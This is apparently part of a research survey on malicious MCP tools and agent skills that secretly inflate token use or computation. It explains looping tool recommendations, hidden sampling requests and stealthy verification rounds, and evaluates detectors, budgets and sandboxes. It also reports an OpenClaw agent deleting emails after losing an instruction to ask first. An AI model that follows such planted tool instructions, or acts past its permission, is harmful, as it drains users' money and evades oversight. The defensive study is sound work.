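Some runs used up their whole budget without producing an answer. With MiniMax-M2, the runs on five of the seven problems stopped at about 8.1 million tokens and 3,000 seconds, so they probably hit a limit, and a different limit would have given a different factor. The 142.4 factor is a ratio of two averages, and averaging the ratios for each problem instead gives about 303.

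An alarm set at 20 times normal usage would miss all 18 averages for the ReAct agent and two of the five for Qwen-Code. Lowering the threshold to five times would catch all five Qwen-Code averages but only seven of the 18 ReAct averages.

### The one defence tested

Lee and colleagues tested one defence, NoWait, which is meant to shorten each output by blocking words that often introduce another round of reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "check". It does not depend on which tools the agent calls or in what order. The table gives the ReAct agent's token factor without NoWait and then with it.

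| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.04 → 1.28 | 2.69 → 2.07 | 2.84 → 2.05 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 5.61 → 3.41 | 10.83 → 8.10 | 8.58 → 7.15 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3.83 → 2.82 | 4.71 → 3.85 | 2.67 → 1.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.11 → 2.74 | 2.52 → 2.03 | 7.03 → 4.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00 → 15.37 | 4.05 → 4.12 | 4.55 → 6.34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.75 → 3.47 | 10.77 → 11.93 | 14.59 → 13.35 |

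The factor fell in 12 combinations and rose in six, including all three for DeepSeek. In total, the attacked runs used only about 16 percent fewer tokens with NoWait. NoWait also lowered Kimi's accuracy on GPQA from 73 to 31 percent when no tool was malicious.

Every run was also limited to 1,000 turns and a tool-call depth of 20 per turn. Lee and colleagues did not try stricter limits or filter the available tools. They conclude that defences should consider the structure of the calls, but they did not test any defence that does this.

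### Faults in the combination

Suppose tool A includes a recommendation to check the work with tool B, B includes one to revise it with tool C, and C includes one to start again with A. Each recommendation is reasonable, and removing any one of them breaks the loop. Even a scanner that describes A perfectly can miss the loop, because nothing in A shows that C leads back to it.

The 58 tools in the larger Qwen-Code set allow 61,712 different three-tool cycles. Given a list of which tools lead to which, a program can find a cycle without trying them all, by following the links until it returns to a tool already on its path. The time this takes grows only with the number of tools and links. Finding the links is harder, because they are written in ordinary language and some appear only in responses during a run. The operator of a site that lists tools also can't know which ones a particular user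 will combine.

When the links are in program code, this kind of search can work well. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that traces paths through an agent's own code and reports costly loops with no effective limit. It reported 74 loops in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them (91.9 percent). However, the researchers assume that the tools are honest, and they exclude loops whose lack of progress isn't visible in the code. The scanner can therefore identify agents that are vulnerable to a malicious loop, but it can't identify the tools that would cause one.

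Data theft raises the same difficulty. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a survey of 12,230 MCP tools, examines attacks that require three capabilities, which are reading outside text, accessing private data and sending that data away. It classes 5,666 of the tools as potentially risky, but only two have all three capabilities. According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), proving that secure tools remain secure when combined is an open problem.

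*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat, notes that Tencent's scanner looks for attack patterns involving several tools, though it credits the scanner with covering only two of the 38 kinds. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) is therefore a little too sweeping in saying that existing MCP security tools treat threats in isolation.

Lee and colleagues ran no scanner on their 14 tools, so they did not show that reviewing each tool separately would have failed. Some of the tools can loop on their own, and a careful reviewer might object to a tool that requires another call. Each of the three groups probably had its own server, in which case a review of any one server would also have covered a complete loop.

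Session totals avoid the need to work out each tool's share of the usage. One of the six attack types in *Persistent Billable State* spreads a loop over several tools, so each tool's record shows only part of it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks with recurring costs. Their limits on the whole session contained all 41 but did not identify the tools responsible.

### Looking for cycles in the call log

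A detector can treat each tool as a node in a graph and draw a directed edge from each tool the agent calls to the next one. A cycle is a path that returns to a tool the agent has already used. The following log and the alarm rule applied to it are invented. The user has asked for the cheapest flight on a certain day, and the two checking tools keep referring the agent to each other.

| Call | Tool | Input | Result | New information |
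|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Page 1 | 20 flights | Yes |
| 2 | Search | Page 2 | 20 more flights | Yes |
| 3 | Search | Page 3 | Time-out error | Yes |
| 4 | Search | Page 3 | 9 more flights | Yes |
| 5 | List check | 49 flights | No duplicates | Yes |
| 6 | Price check | 49 flights | Prices are current | Yes |
| 7 | List check | Same 49 flights | No duplicates | No |
| 8 | Price check | Same 49 flights | Prices are current | No |

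The eight calls give seven edges. Search leads to Search three times, Search to List check once, List check to Price check twice, and Price check to List check once. The graph has two cycles, one from Search to itself and one between the two checking tools.

Flagging edges by frequency alone picks out the wrong cycle. The four edge counts (3, 1, 2 and 1) have a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A rule that flags any edge more than 1.4 standard deviations above the mean sets the limit at 2.91. It flags the legitimate search, which has a count of three, and misses the useless checks.

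*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop only if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Call 2 doesn't count because it asks for a different page. Call 4 repeats call 3, but it doesn't count either because the retry succeeds and returns new flights. Calls 7 and 8 meet both conditions, since they repeat the input and the result of calls 5 and 6.

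A detector could raise an alarm when an agent completes a cycle consisting only of such repeats. Here that happens after call 8, and the alarm lists both checking tools. Legitimate status checks would also trigger it, since an agent waiting for a long job may ask for its status many times and get "still running" each time. The host could exempt status requests, or allow them to repeat for a certain amount of time.

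Exact comparison would probably miss many of Lee and colleagues' loops. Several of their tools take an analysis or a revised solution as input, and the agent is likely to word these differently on each pass. The detector would have to compare meanings, or check whether anything outside the conversation, such as a file or a test result, had changed. The budget system from Chen, Lyu and colleagues already checks outside records.

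How far back the detector looks also matters. The loop measure in *TIDE* (2026) counts a cycle only when the same one occurs twice in immediate succession, so a call to a benign tool between two passes would hide the loop. This could easily happen in practice. In most of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, the malicious tools used about as many tokens, or more, alongside 100 benign tools as they did alone. For GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, the token multiplier rose from 7.6 to 14.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that benign calls mixed in with the loop make the repetition less regular. Comparing each step with the whole run, as Chen, Singh and colleagues do, avoids this weakness.

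### Measured detection and false alarms

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) tested the combination of order and content on 1,575 runs of a stock-market agent. None of the tools was malicious, but 57 runs contained wasteful cycles. One detector counted how often one step started another, using the 1.4-standard-deviation rule from the example above. Another looked for repeated sequences of steps, and a third looked for steps with similar outputs. A fourth looked for repeated sequences first and then checked whether the outputs were similar.

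| What the detector compares | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each link | 44% | 35% | 5% |
| Repeated sequences | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 91% | 18% | 16% |
| Sequences, then outputs | 86% | 2% | 62% |

The combined detector missed slightly more cycles than either of its parts but raised far fewer false alarms. Many of the false alarms from output similarity came from a tool that returns daily share prices. A method designed for text rates long lists of prices for two companies as very similar, even when the numbers differ. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that did best on these same runs, so the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

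A more basic problem is that agents often loop even when their tools are honest. Chen, Singh and colleagues used exact matching to detect loops in runs on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that agents solve through tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history available, and in 57.3 percent when the host shortened the history by summarising it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped in 21.3 and 34.3 percent, respectively. A defender who treated every exact repeat as evidence of a malicious tool would therefore accuse honest tools in between a fifth and over half of these runs.

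Looser matching makes this worse. Near-duplicate calls, such as those with a small change to an argument, occurred in 75.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's tasks with the full history, and more often in tasks that it solved. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, also found more looping in longer tasks. GPT-5.5 looped in 22 percent of runs on tasks of one to three steps and 70 percent on tasks of eleven or more. An alarm therefore needs a baseline from tasks of similar length, run with the same method of shortening the history.

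Waiting for more repeats before raising an alarm only partly helps. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repetitive only from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same situation. Such steps occurred in 159 of 334 tasks across three benchmarks, but the agent still completed 24 of those tasks. The study treats repetition as a sign that the agent needs help, not as proof of failure.

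### Responding to a loop

Refusing a repeated call does not necessarily save tokens. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a blocker that responded to repeated calls with the earlier result and a warning. The agent still had to write each call before the blocker could refuse it, and it used 24,900 tokens per task with the blocker and 23,900 without. Ending the run when a detector found that the agent was stuck reduced token use to 21,600 per task, but the success rate fell from 25.1 to 21.7 percent.

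Reminding the agent gave mixed results. In Chen, Singh and colleagues' test, reminders did not reduce the loop rate, which was 58.7 percent with them and 57.3 percent without. In *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that runs genetics software, a similar message to stop and summarise ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Neither study used malicious tools. A malicious tool could keep requesting more calls after the reminder, so the host would do better to disable the tools in the cycle and let the agent continue with the others. Nobody seems to have tested that response, or any of these detectors, on Lee and colleagues' tools.

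## Tests in deployed agent software

Zhou and colleagues measured inflated tool calls in an emulator, where tools return fixed values and the agent has little else to work with. An agent in everyday use usually also has a command line and can write and run its own scripts. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested how much a malicious tool could waste under those conditions. They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and extend with skills. Its public registry, ClawHub, holds over 5,700 skills.

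### A malicious skill in OpenClaw

The skill in the experiment fetches news headlines. It returns the correct ones, but only after the agent has gone through several rounds of pointless verification. Dong and colleagues tried three settings (light, medium and heavy in the table), each with more rounds and longer inputs than the last. They paid for the model calls as an ordinary user would. Costs are at list prices, without any discount for cached text.

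| Model and setting | Input tokens | Factor | Output tokens | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, normal request | 13,337 | | 267 | | $0.019 |
| Light | 57,363 | 4.3 | 908 | 3.4 | $0.081 |
| Medium | 91,556 | 6.9 | 567 | 2.1 | $0.120 |
| Heavy | 218,697 | 16.4 | 1,273 | 4.8 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, normal request | 54,011 | | 719 | | $0.008 |
| Light | 149,523 | 2.8 | 2,636 | 3.7 | $0.022 |
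| Medium | 147,991 | 2.7 | 2,139 | 3.0 | $0.021 |
| Heavy | 154,844 | 2.9 | 3,667 | 5.1 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, normal request | 60,593 | | 343 | | $0.187 |
| Light | 256,792 | 4.2 | 1,943 | 5.7 | $0.800 |
| Medium | 229,354 | 3.8 | 3,634 | 10.6 | $0.743 |
| Heavy (no result) | 310,394 | 5.1 | 5,333 | 15.5 | $1.011 |

In these tests, output tokens rose two- to 16-fold and never exceeded 5,333 per case, compared with a 66- to 658-fold rise in the emulator. The attacks and models differ, but the rise was smaller partly because the agents used scripts to generate the long inputs instead of writing them out. Gemini wrote some of the inputs itself before switching to a script. DeepSeek started scripting early, and its heavy setting used only 4 percent more input than its light one.

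The scripts did little to reduce input, because the agent still had to send its whole context to the model at every step. At the list prices used for these figures, input made up 89 to 97 percent of the cost in all nine attacked cases. A defender who counted only output, as Zhou and colleagues did, would have missed most of the cost.

The factors are less exact than they look. The normal request is a comparable everyday one, not the same skill without the verification procedure. Gemini's factor of 16.4 is also high largely because its baseline is small. In the heavy setting, it used fewer tokens in total than Claude and added fewer over its baseline. A separate table in the paper, based on single representative runs, gives Gemini a factor of 8.89 in the heavy setting. The abstract still reports an earlier round with Gemini alone, in which token use rose six- to sevenfold. Zhang, Xia and colleagues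 give the same range for an attack in OpenClaw, so both figures probably come from the same result.

### Text that stays in the context

According to Dong and colleagues, OpenClaw puts the documentation of every enabled skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Like a tool description, the documentation adds to the input at every call, even if the agent never uses the skill. Tool inputs and outputs stay in the session history, as in other agents.

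Suppose that a skill's documentation has d tokens, that the tool returns a response of r tokens after the k-th model call, and that the session has n calls. The skill then adds

nd + (n − k)r

input tokens. With 3,000 tokens of documentation, a 5,000-token response after the fourth call and 20 calls in all, that comes to 60,000 + 80,000 = 140,000 tokens from 8,000 tokens of text.

The host can calculate the first term exactly, since it has the text of every skill and can count its calls to the model. It could show the user this fixed overhead before installation. The host can also easily attribute the second term to a tool if it labels each response with its source.

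A skill is harder to catch when its documentation changes the agent's general behavior. The system prompt includes the skill's instructions alongside OpenClaw's own, so they could make the agent wordier in every task. The extra tokens would then appear in final answers and in calls to other tools, and counting tokens by tool would attribute them to the wrong tools. To detect the increase, the host would have to run the same requests with the skill enabled and disabled, and compare the totals.

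OpenClaw can run skills at fixed intervals without anyone present, which multiplies whatever a skill costs. If the request in the experiment ran every hour with Claude, the light setting would add about $15 a day at list prices. Dong and colleagues describe long documentation, verbose responses and scheduled runs as separate ways to waste tokens, but leave measuring each one to later work. They did not turn on scheduled runs in the main experiment.

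### Paying for recovery

The most expensive case in the table was also the only one that failed. In the heavy setting, Claude used over 310,000 input tokens and cost about a quarter more than in the light setting, but the user got no headlines. In the earlier round with Gemini, the failed configuration also cost more than the successful ones, at about nine times the normal amount.

Recovery uses many tokens because it comes late, when the context is already long, and each failed attempt makes it longer. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step, the first five steps use 60,000 input tokens and the five recovery steps that follow use another 85,000.

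A non-malicious tool that breaks halfway through a task sets off the same behaviour, so a costly recovery is weak evidence of malicious intent. It is still sensible for the agent to stop and ask the user, who may not want to pay for more retries.

Claude's run also filled its context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. OpenClaw then compacted the history, replacing older messages with a shorter version. Compaction can drop the user's instructions. Dong and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that started deleting emails after it had lost an instruction to ask first. A spending limit stated only in the conversation could disappear in the same way, so the host program has to enforce it.

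The other problem is that a meter showing the current context size drops after compaction, although the user has already paid for the discarded text. Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct Claude's total from the maximum window size and the tokens after compaction. Adding up the usage figures the provider returns with each call avoids the problem.

### What the screen, the log and the bill contained

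What a user could see depended on the interface. A chat window can show each tool call with its arguments, and a long series of calls for one headline request would look odd. A terminal that shows the agent's progress may replace the calls with brief status messages. A scheduled run may show nothing at the time, although the calls are still in the log and the provider's usage records.

In one successful heavy run, Gemini made nine more model calls and six more tool calls than in the matching normal run, and took 56 seconds longer. A DeepSeek run with a variant of the skill made six more model calls and two more tool calls, and took 24 seconds longer. Dong and colleagues combine such differences into a stealth score,

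1/(1 + Σ wᵢΔᵢ),

where each Δ is the increase in one quantity (model calls, tool calls, repairs or time) relative to the normal run, and each weight w is how clearly the interface exposes it. A run with a wrong answer scores zero. With every weight set to one, DeepSeek's run scored 0.181 and Gemini's 0.081, so DeepSeek's was the less conspicuous. But nobody asked people to watch these runs, and the weights for a real interface are unknown.

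Dong and colleagues did not test any defences or measure detection rates. They call for controls on a skill's cumulative use and leave circuit breakers to future research. Their figures can still be used to check the simple cost alarm, set at a multiple of each model's normal use. The table shows how many of the nine attacked cases would trigger it.

| Alarm level | Input tokens | Output tokens | Either |
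|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 times | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 times | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 times | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An alarm set at 20 times normal, which seemed more than adequate in light of the emulator results, catches none of these cases. An alarm at five times normal catches two-thirds of them if the host monitors input and output separately. Monitoring both can as much as double the false alarms, and their number can't be estimated from a single normal figure per model.

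A fixed spending cap works poorly across models. At list prices, a cap of $0.10, the amount in Zhang, Xia and colleagues' test, would interrupt the normal Claude request but allow all three DeepSeek attacks. Token use varies less between models than prices do, but the light attack on Gemini still used fewer input tokens than a normal request to Claude.

Prompt caching can make the bill a weaker signal than the token count. In the heavy setting, Claude's uncached input rose only from 9,113 to 14,995 tokens, while its cached input rose from 51,480 to 295,399. If cached text cost a tenth of the full rate, Claude's input cost would rise 3.1-fold instead of 5.1-fold, and DeepSeek's 2.2-fold instead of 2.9-fold. Gemini's would still rise about 16-fold. The splits between cached and uncached input are uncertain because Dong and colleagues had provider data for only some of them. Three of the six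 have the same cached share, 90.6 percent, which suggests an estimate.

Reviewing skills at the registry would not cover every route either. Dong and colleagues point out that a malicious skill can also arrive through a compromised package that a legitimate skill depends on, through someone with access to the user's files, or from the agent itself, which can write new skills. A meter in the host works the same way however the skill arrived.

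### Work requested through sampling

A server can also openly request model output through MCP's sampling feature. The server sends a prompt to the client, which runs it through the user's model and returns the completion. This lets a simple tool summarise or classify text without a model of its own. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how a malicious server could misuse sampling in a widely used but unnamed coding assistant.

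The user asked the assistant to summarise a source file. The model called a summary tool, and the server responded with a sampling request that contained the code, a prompt for the summary, and an instruction to write a short piece of fiction. The client sent the whole request to the model and returned both the summary and the story to the server. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw an ordinary summary.

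The user paid for the story, which was about 1,000 words, or roughly 1,300 tokens. At $15 per million output tokens, the rate behind Dong and colleagues' Claude figures, it cost about two cents. That is trivial for a single request, but a server that made such a request on every call, for every user, could collect a great deal of free model output.

The full text appeared in the server's console output, which few users would have reason to open. Unit 42 notes that the result depends on how this assistant presents tool output, and other hosts might display the whole response or warn the user.

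Outside work that arrives in a tool's response, as in LeechHijack, becomes part of the agent's conversation. A sampling request is a separate call to the model, and the protocol doesn't require the host to copy it into that conversation. A judge that reads only the agent's main log could therefore miss the request.

### Accounts for each server

The client is in a much better position than the log judge because it relays the entire exchange. It can store the full prompt, the completion, the server's name and the tool call that led to the request, but it can't rely on the protocol for the token count. *Sampling* (2026), the section on this feature in the current Model Context Protocol specification, includes the message, its role, the model's name and the reason generation stopped in the result sent back to the server, but no usage figures. The client has to take those from the provider's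 response and add them to a running total for each server.

A hypothetical example shows which numbers are worth recording. Two servers summarise the same file, but one is malicious and requests an extra 1,000 words.

| Tokens per request | Honest server | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4,000 | 4,050 |
| Output | 200 | 1,500 |
| Total | 4,200 | 5,550 |
| Displayed to the user | 150 | 150 |
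| Generated but not displayed | 50 | 1,350 |

The total rises by 32 percent, which a longer file could easily cause. Output rises 7.5-fold and undisplayed text 27-fold. A server's total is therefore useful for billing, but comparing the amounts of generated and displayed text is a better way to detect extra work.

A wide gap between the text generated and the text displayed is not proof of abuse, because an honest tool that summarises each chapter of a book before summarising the whole also generates far more than it displays. The client has the prompt, so a person or a language model can check whether the undisplayed text served the user's request. For this comparison, the client should use the completion it relayed, not the tool's final result, because the server controls how much of the completion appears in that result.

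Sampling also allows a check before any tokens are used. Each request must state a maximum number of output tokens, which the client must respect. The server chooses this limit, so the limit alone doesn't protect the client, but the client can use it to calculate the highest possible price and refuse the request if it is too high. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 4,050 input tokens and a limit of 500 output tokens can cost at most two cents.

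Unit 42 recommends token limits for each type of operation, limits on how often a server may make requests, and alarms for unusual token use. It also recommends scanning requests and responses for signs of prompt injection, such as hidden characters or attempts to give the model a new role. A limit of a few hundred tokens for summaries would have stopped most of the story. A text scan might well have missed the request for fiction, since such requests are ordinary.

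The group did not report testing any of these measures on its malicious server. It showed that the attack works in one product but gave no detection rate or false positive rate.

### User approval and the end of sampling

The specification relies heavily on the user, who should always be able to deny a sampling request, see and edit the prompt, and review the completion before it goes to the server. These controls, along with rate limits in the client, are marked SHOULD, a strong recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, rather than MUST, which is binding. A host that approved every request automatically could still conform to the protocol.

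Approving requests also demands a lot of the user. Model Context Protocol's *sampling with tools* describes an extension that lets servers "run their own agentic loops using the client's tokens". A server may include its own tools in a sampling request and then continue for several rounds. In the specification's example, which asks about the weather in Paris and London, the user approves four separate steps before the answer is complete. Unit 42's case involved only one request, but a careful user would have had to read past a whole source file to find the extra instruction. Unit 42 does not report whether the assistant displayed the request.

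Each further round contains all the earlier messages, so token use grows as it does with an agent's own context. A budget for each request would not account for this growth, so the client needs a budget for the server's whole series of requests.

Few clients supported sampling. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal behind the July deprecation, Van Gent (2026) says this is partly because approval is hard to implement correctly. Van Gent also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features being retired. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it.

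Until then, the July version makes attribution easier because each sampling request belongs to an identifiable tool call. In earlier versions, a server could send a sampling request to the client over an open connection. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, the server now answers a tool call by stating that it needs more input, and the client repeats the call with the completion attached.

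The replacement for sampling may be harder to monitor. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, a guide for developers who write servers in TypeScript, advises them to call a model provider directly with their own API key. If the developer pays for that key, the server doesn't use the user's quota. But a server that runs on the user's machine may well require the user's key instead. Its requests would then bypass the client, which could no longer track them.

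### Incidents outside the laboratory

No first-hand report seems to document a published agent tool or skill that secretly mined cryptocurrency or drained its users' tokens. The well-documented cases involve theft and remote control. VirusTotal (2026) used Code Insight, a service that analyses what code does using a language model, to identify 314 malicious skills from a single ClawHub account. The skills were presented as finance trackers, updaters and similar programs, and VirusTotal describes the account as consistently delivering malware.

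The security company Koi audited ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious skills. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), 335 of them included instructions to install a fake prerequisite that stole passwords and other data. A few others contained a backdoor or sent the agent's credentials to an outside address.

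The lack of known cases is weak evidence that hidden consumption is rare. Password stealers are familiar malware with known servers and files, and reviewers look for them. A skill that only wastes tokens may contain no malicious program, and in the *MalTool* tests VirusTotal's antivirus engines missed every tool that took over a processor. A victim would also find it hard to prove hidden consumption, since a large bill could come from a difficult task, a looping agent or a legitimate tool that failed. A convincing report would need the version of the skill, the provider's usage record for each call, and a comparison with the skill removed.

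The malware in Koi's audit could capture API keys, and the thefts may already have led to some hidden consumption. However, nobody seems to have traced charges on a stolen key back to a skill.

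## Analysing and restricting tool code

Alarms, meters and log judges react only once a tool has started to use resources. A defender can act earlier by analysing the tool's code before it runs or by limiting what it can do. Two systems from 2026 do this, but they were designed mainly to prevent data leaks, injected commands and careless permissions, so protection against hidden consumption is at best a side benefit.

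### Agent Audit and mistakes in honest code

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program that developers can use to check an agent before deploying it. The program runs four scanners in parallel. One analyses Python code, including the code that assembles prompts, and the others look for exposed passwords and keys, unsafe MCP configuration files and excessive privileges. A rule engine with 57 rules then removes duplicate findings and gives each remaining one a confidence score.

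The Python scanner uses taint analysis to check whether data an outsider might control, such as a tool's arguments or a model's output, can reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command. A finding in a function the agent can call starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for ordinary code. If the code checks or cleans the data on the way, the scanner multiplies the confidence by 0.2, so 0.90 becomes 0.18. It treats any finding below 0.30 as a probable false alarm.

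The group built its own benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. Agent Audit found 40 of them and raised six false alarms, for a precision of 87 percent. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit 11, both without false alarms. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, probably its own source code, which has exactly that many lines. The false positive rate is unknown because the benchmark doesn't count the harmless places where the scanner could have raised an alarm. Users may get worse results, since the same people wrote the rules and the benchmark. According to *AgentLens* (2026), Agent Audit found no confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents.

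The benchmark covers injection and code execution, MCP configuration, and data and authentication, but not resource use. The scanner's two closest checks warn about an excessive number of MCP servers and about agents that can repeat steps without limit. The second is useful because a step limit also shortens a run that a malicious tool tries to prolong. However, it finds a gap in the user's own agent and does not examine the tool.

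Searching for a missing setting also isn't enough to establish that a limit works. Hou and colleagues' scanner for endless loops checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path, because a cap on an inner call doesn't stop an outer loop from making that call again. Its code analysis alone reported 340 loops, of which only 68 were real. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the relevant code and cut the list to 74 without losing any of the 68. When GPT-5.5 read the Python files one at a time, without the analysis, it found 23 of the 68 and raised 183 alarms, though it had only part of the code.

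Taint analysis looks for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let outside data do harm. It can miss deliberate abuse, because a long calculation that a tool's developer has added on purpose may not involve outside data at all. An honest developer will fix a mistake after a warning, but a malicious one already knows about the calculation, so the user or the listing site has to run the scan.

### Working out a tool's effects

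*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) describes a way to restrict tools according to their effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust. It follows the code from each tool's starting point to every library call that has an effect, and lists the effects it finds in a summary. Before each tool call, the user's client compares the summary with a policy for the current session. The policy might allow network access in general but forbid it while the agent is handling confidential code.

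This analysis has to cover every possible run. If a tool writes to whatever path the agent supplies, the code alone doesn't determine whether the file will go in the project folder or among the system's settings, so the analysis must assume that either could happen. A policy that permits writing only in the project folder would then block every call to the tool, including the harmless ones.

Small sandboxes inside the tool solve this problem. The developer wraps each effect, such as a file write, in a check. The client sends the permitted folders with the call, and the check compares the actual path with them just before the write. The static analysis then only has to confirm that every effect goes through a check and that no code changes the client's settings before they reach it. The client can allow the call, and the write fails only if its path is forbidden.

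Adam and colleagues tested three tasks, each in a harmless and a harmful version, by replaying recorded sessions.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with sandboxes for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

One of the harmful versions was a file-writing tool that secretly sent out usage statistics, a mild form of Trojan tool. Six cases are enough to show that the idea can work but far too few to estimate accuracy. Adam and colleagues did not measure overhead.

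The policies can restrict folders, web domains and network addresses, but not processor time, memory or the amount of data that a tool sends to a permitted domain. Adam and colleagues mention a planning tool without external effects, which their system would allow under any policy. A tool that only calculated for an hour would also pass, because pure computation doesn't count as an effect. A mining tool has to send its results somewhere, though, so a policy that restricts its network access could still prevent the attacker from profiting.

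### Tools whose code the user can't read

Users of the Brown system don't need a tool's source code, because the developer runs the analysis and the server sends the summary when the client connects. But the client needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program is running, but they do not list it among the parts of their prototype.

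If a developer supplies no summary, the client has to block the tool or trust it. Blocking is safer but would currently rule out almost every tool. Many tools are also written in Python or JavaScript, where this kind of analysis is harder than in Rust and would probably cause more false rejections.

Without code or a summary, a scanner can check only the tool's own description. King and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner this way, using fixed patterns and no language model, on 1,907 sessions with MCP servers. It flagged 15.9 percent of the malicious sessions and 16.3 percent of the harmless ones, so a flag was not evidence of tampering. None of the scanner's ten rule sets covers resource use.

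### Limits set by the operating system

An operating system can limit a program's resources without inspecting its code. Linux does this with control groups, sets of processes whose combined resource use the system measures and restricts. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a controller that places each shell command from an agent in its own control group and records the command's running time and peak memory. They wanted to share servers efficiently between agents and did not test malicious tools. Their measurements of 144 coding tasks are still useful because they show how much an honest agent uses.

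The agents used little processor time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average task took 5.8 minutes and used 13.2 percent of one core. With GLM-4.7-Flash, it took 10.8 minutes and used 7.6 percent. Multiplying these averages gives about 46 and 49 seconds of full use of one core per task. A hidden calculation that fully used one core for ten minutes would raise the total to 13 or 14 times its usual level, so even a crude limit on processor time should catch it. Other kinds of work, such as video editing, would need a much higher limit.

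Memory is harder to limit. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. A fixed limit near the average would kill this legitimate task, while one near the peak would leave almost 4 GB free for hidden work most of the time. Past runs don't help much in setting limits either, since three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Memory can also build up during a task. Between 85 and 97 percent of tasks, depending on the model, included three or more consecutive runs of the same test command, and in the worst case these repeats left 502 MB of memory unreleased.

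Zheng and colleagues' controller slows or freezes a process before resorting to killing it, because a killed agent loses its work. They replayed three workloads that together needed about 1,233 MB of memory, with only 1,100 MB available. The system killed one of the three without the controller, but all three finished with it, and the highest-priority one took 2.8 percent longer.

A separate control group for each call also identifies the command responsible, but can't always be created. *TideSand* (2026) rebuilt the controller for a comparison, but could not create such groups for commands in its containers and used one group for the whole sandbox. A limit on the whole sandbox still caps the loss, but doesn't identify the tool. An MCP server that keeps running between calls would need its own group, since the shell wrapper doesn't cover it.

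### A file converter with a hidden calculation

A hypothetical tool runs on the user's machine and converts documents by passing the file name to a conversion program. Normally, conversion takes four seconds of processor time. The table compares three malicious versions of the tool. The hidden calculation takes another 600 seconds, the policy forbids network access, and the developer has wrapped every effect in a sandbox.

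| What the converter adds | Agent Audit | Effect analysis | Limit of 40 processor seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation | No finding | Allows the call | Stops it after 40 seconds |
| A calculation whose result goes to an outside server | Probably no finding | Blocks the call or the transfer | Stops it after 40 seconds |
| A response that makes the agent's model write more | No finding | Allows the call | No effect |

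Agent Audit would still warn of a possible command injection if the converter's code passes the file name to the conversion program without checking it. A legitimate converter with the same mistake would get the same warning, so the warning would not reveal the calculation.

The effect summary would list reading a file, writing a file and starting another program, all of which a converter needs. Sending out the result would add a network effect. If the developer had left that effect outside a sandbox, the client would block the call before the calculation began. If the effect were sandboxed, the client might allow the call and block only the transfer, after the processor had already done the work.

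The processor limit is the only one of the three that stops the calculation. The user loses at most 40 seconds of processor time instead of 600, but may not get the document if the calculation runs before the conversion. The limit has to be on total processor time, because a limit on speed, such as half a core, would let all 604 seconds of work finish and stretch the call to about 20 minutes. A long scanned document could take more than 40 seconds to convert even without the hidden calculation, so the limit should depend on the size of the file.

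None of these methods detects the extra tokens in the third version, because the model runs on the provider's hardware. A code analyser treats the tool's response as ordinary text, whatever the model then does with it. The user's processor is mostly idle while the model generates text, and Zheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's output tokens and its peak memory (−0.14).

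Measuring network traffic wouldn't help much either. At roughly four bytes per token, the 81,830 output tokens that Llama-3.3-70B wrote in Zhou and colleagues' attack come to about 330 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs.

### Other defences since March 2026

Restricting the agent can reduce token use where restricting the tool can't. Li and colleagues tested information-flow control, which tracks data from untrusted sources and limits what the agent may do with it. It cut average token use under their attack on GLM-4.6 from 32.4 to 9.0 times the normal level, a large reduction that still leaves the attack successful.

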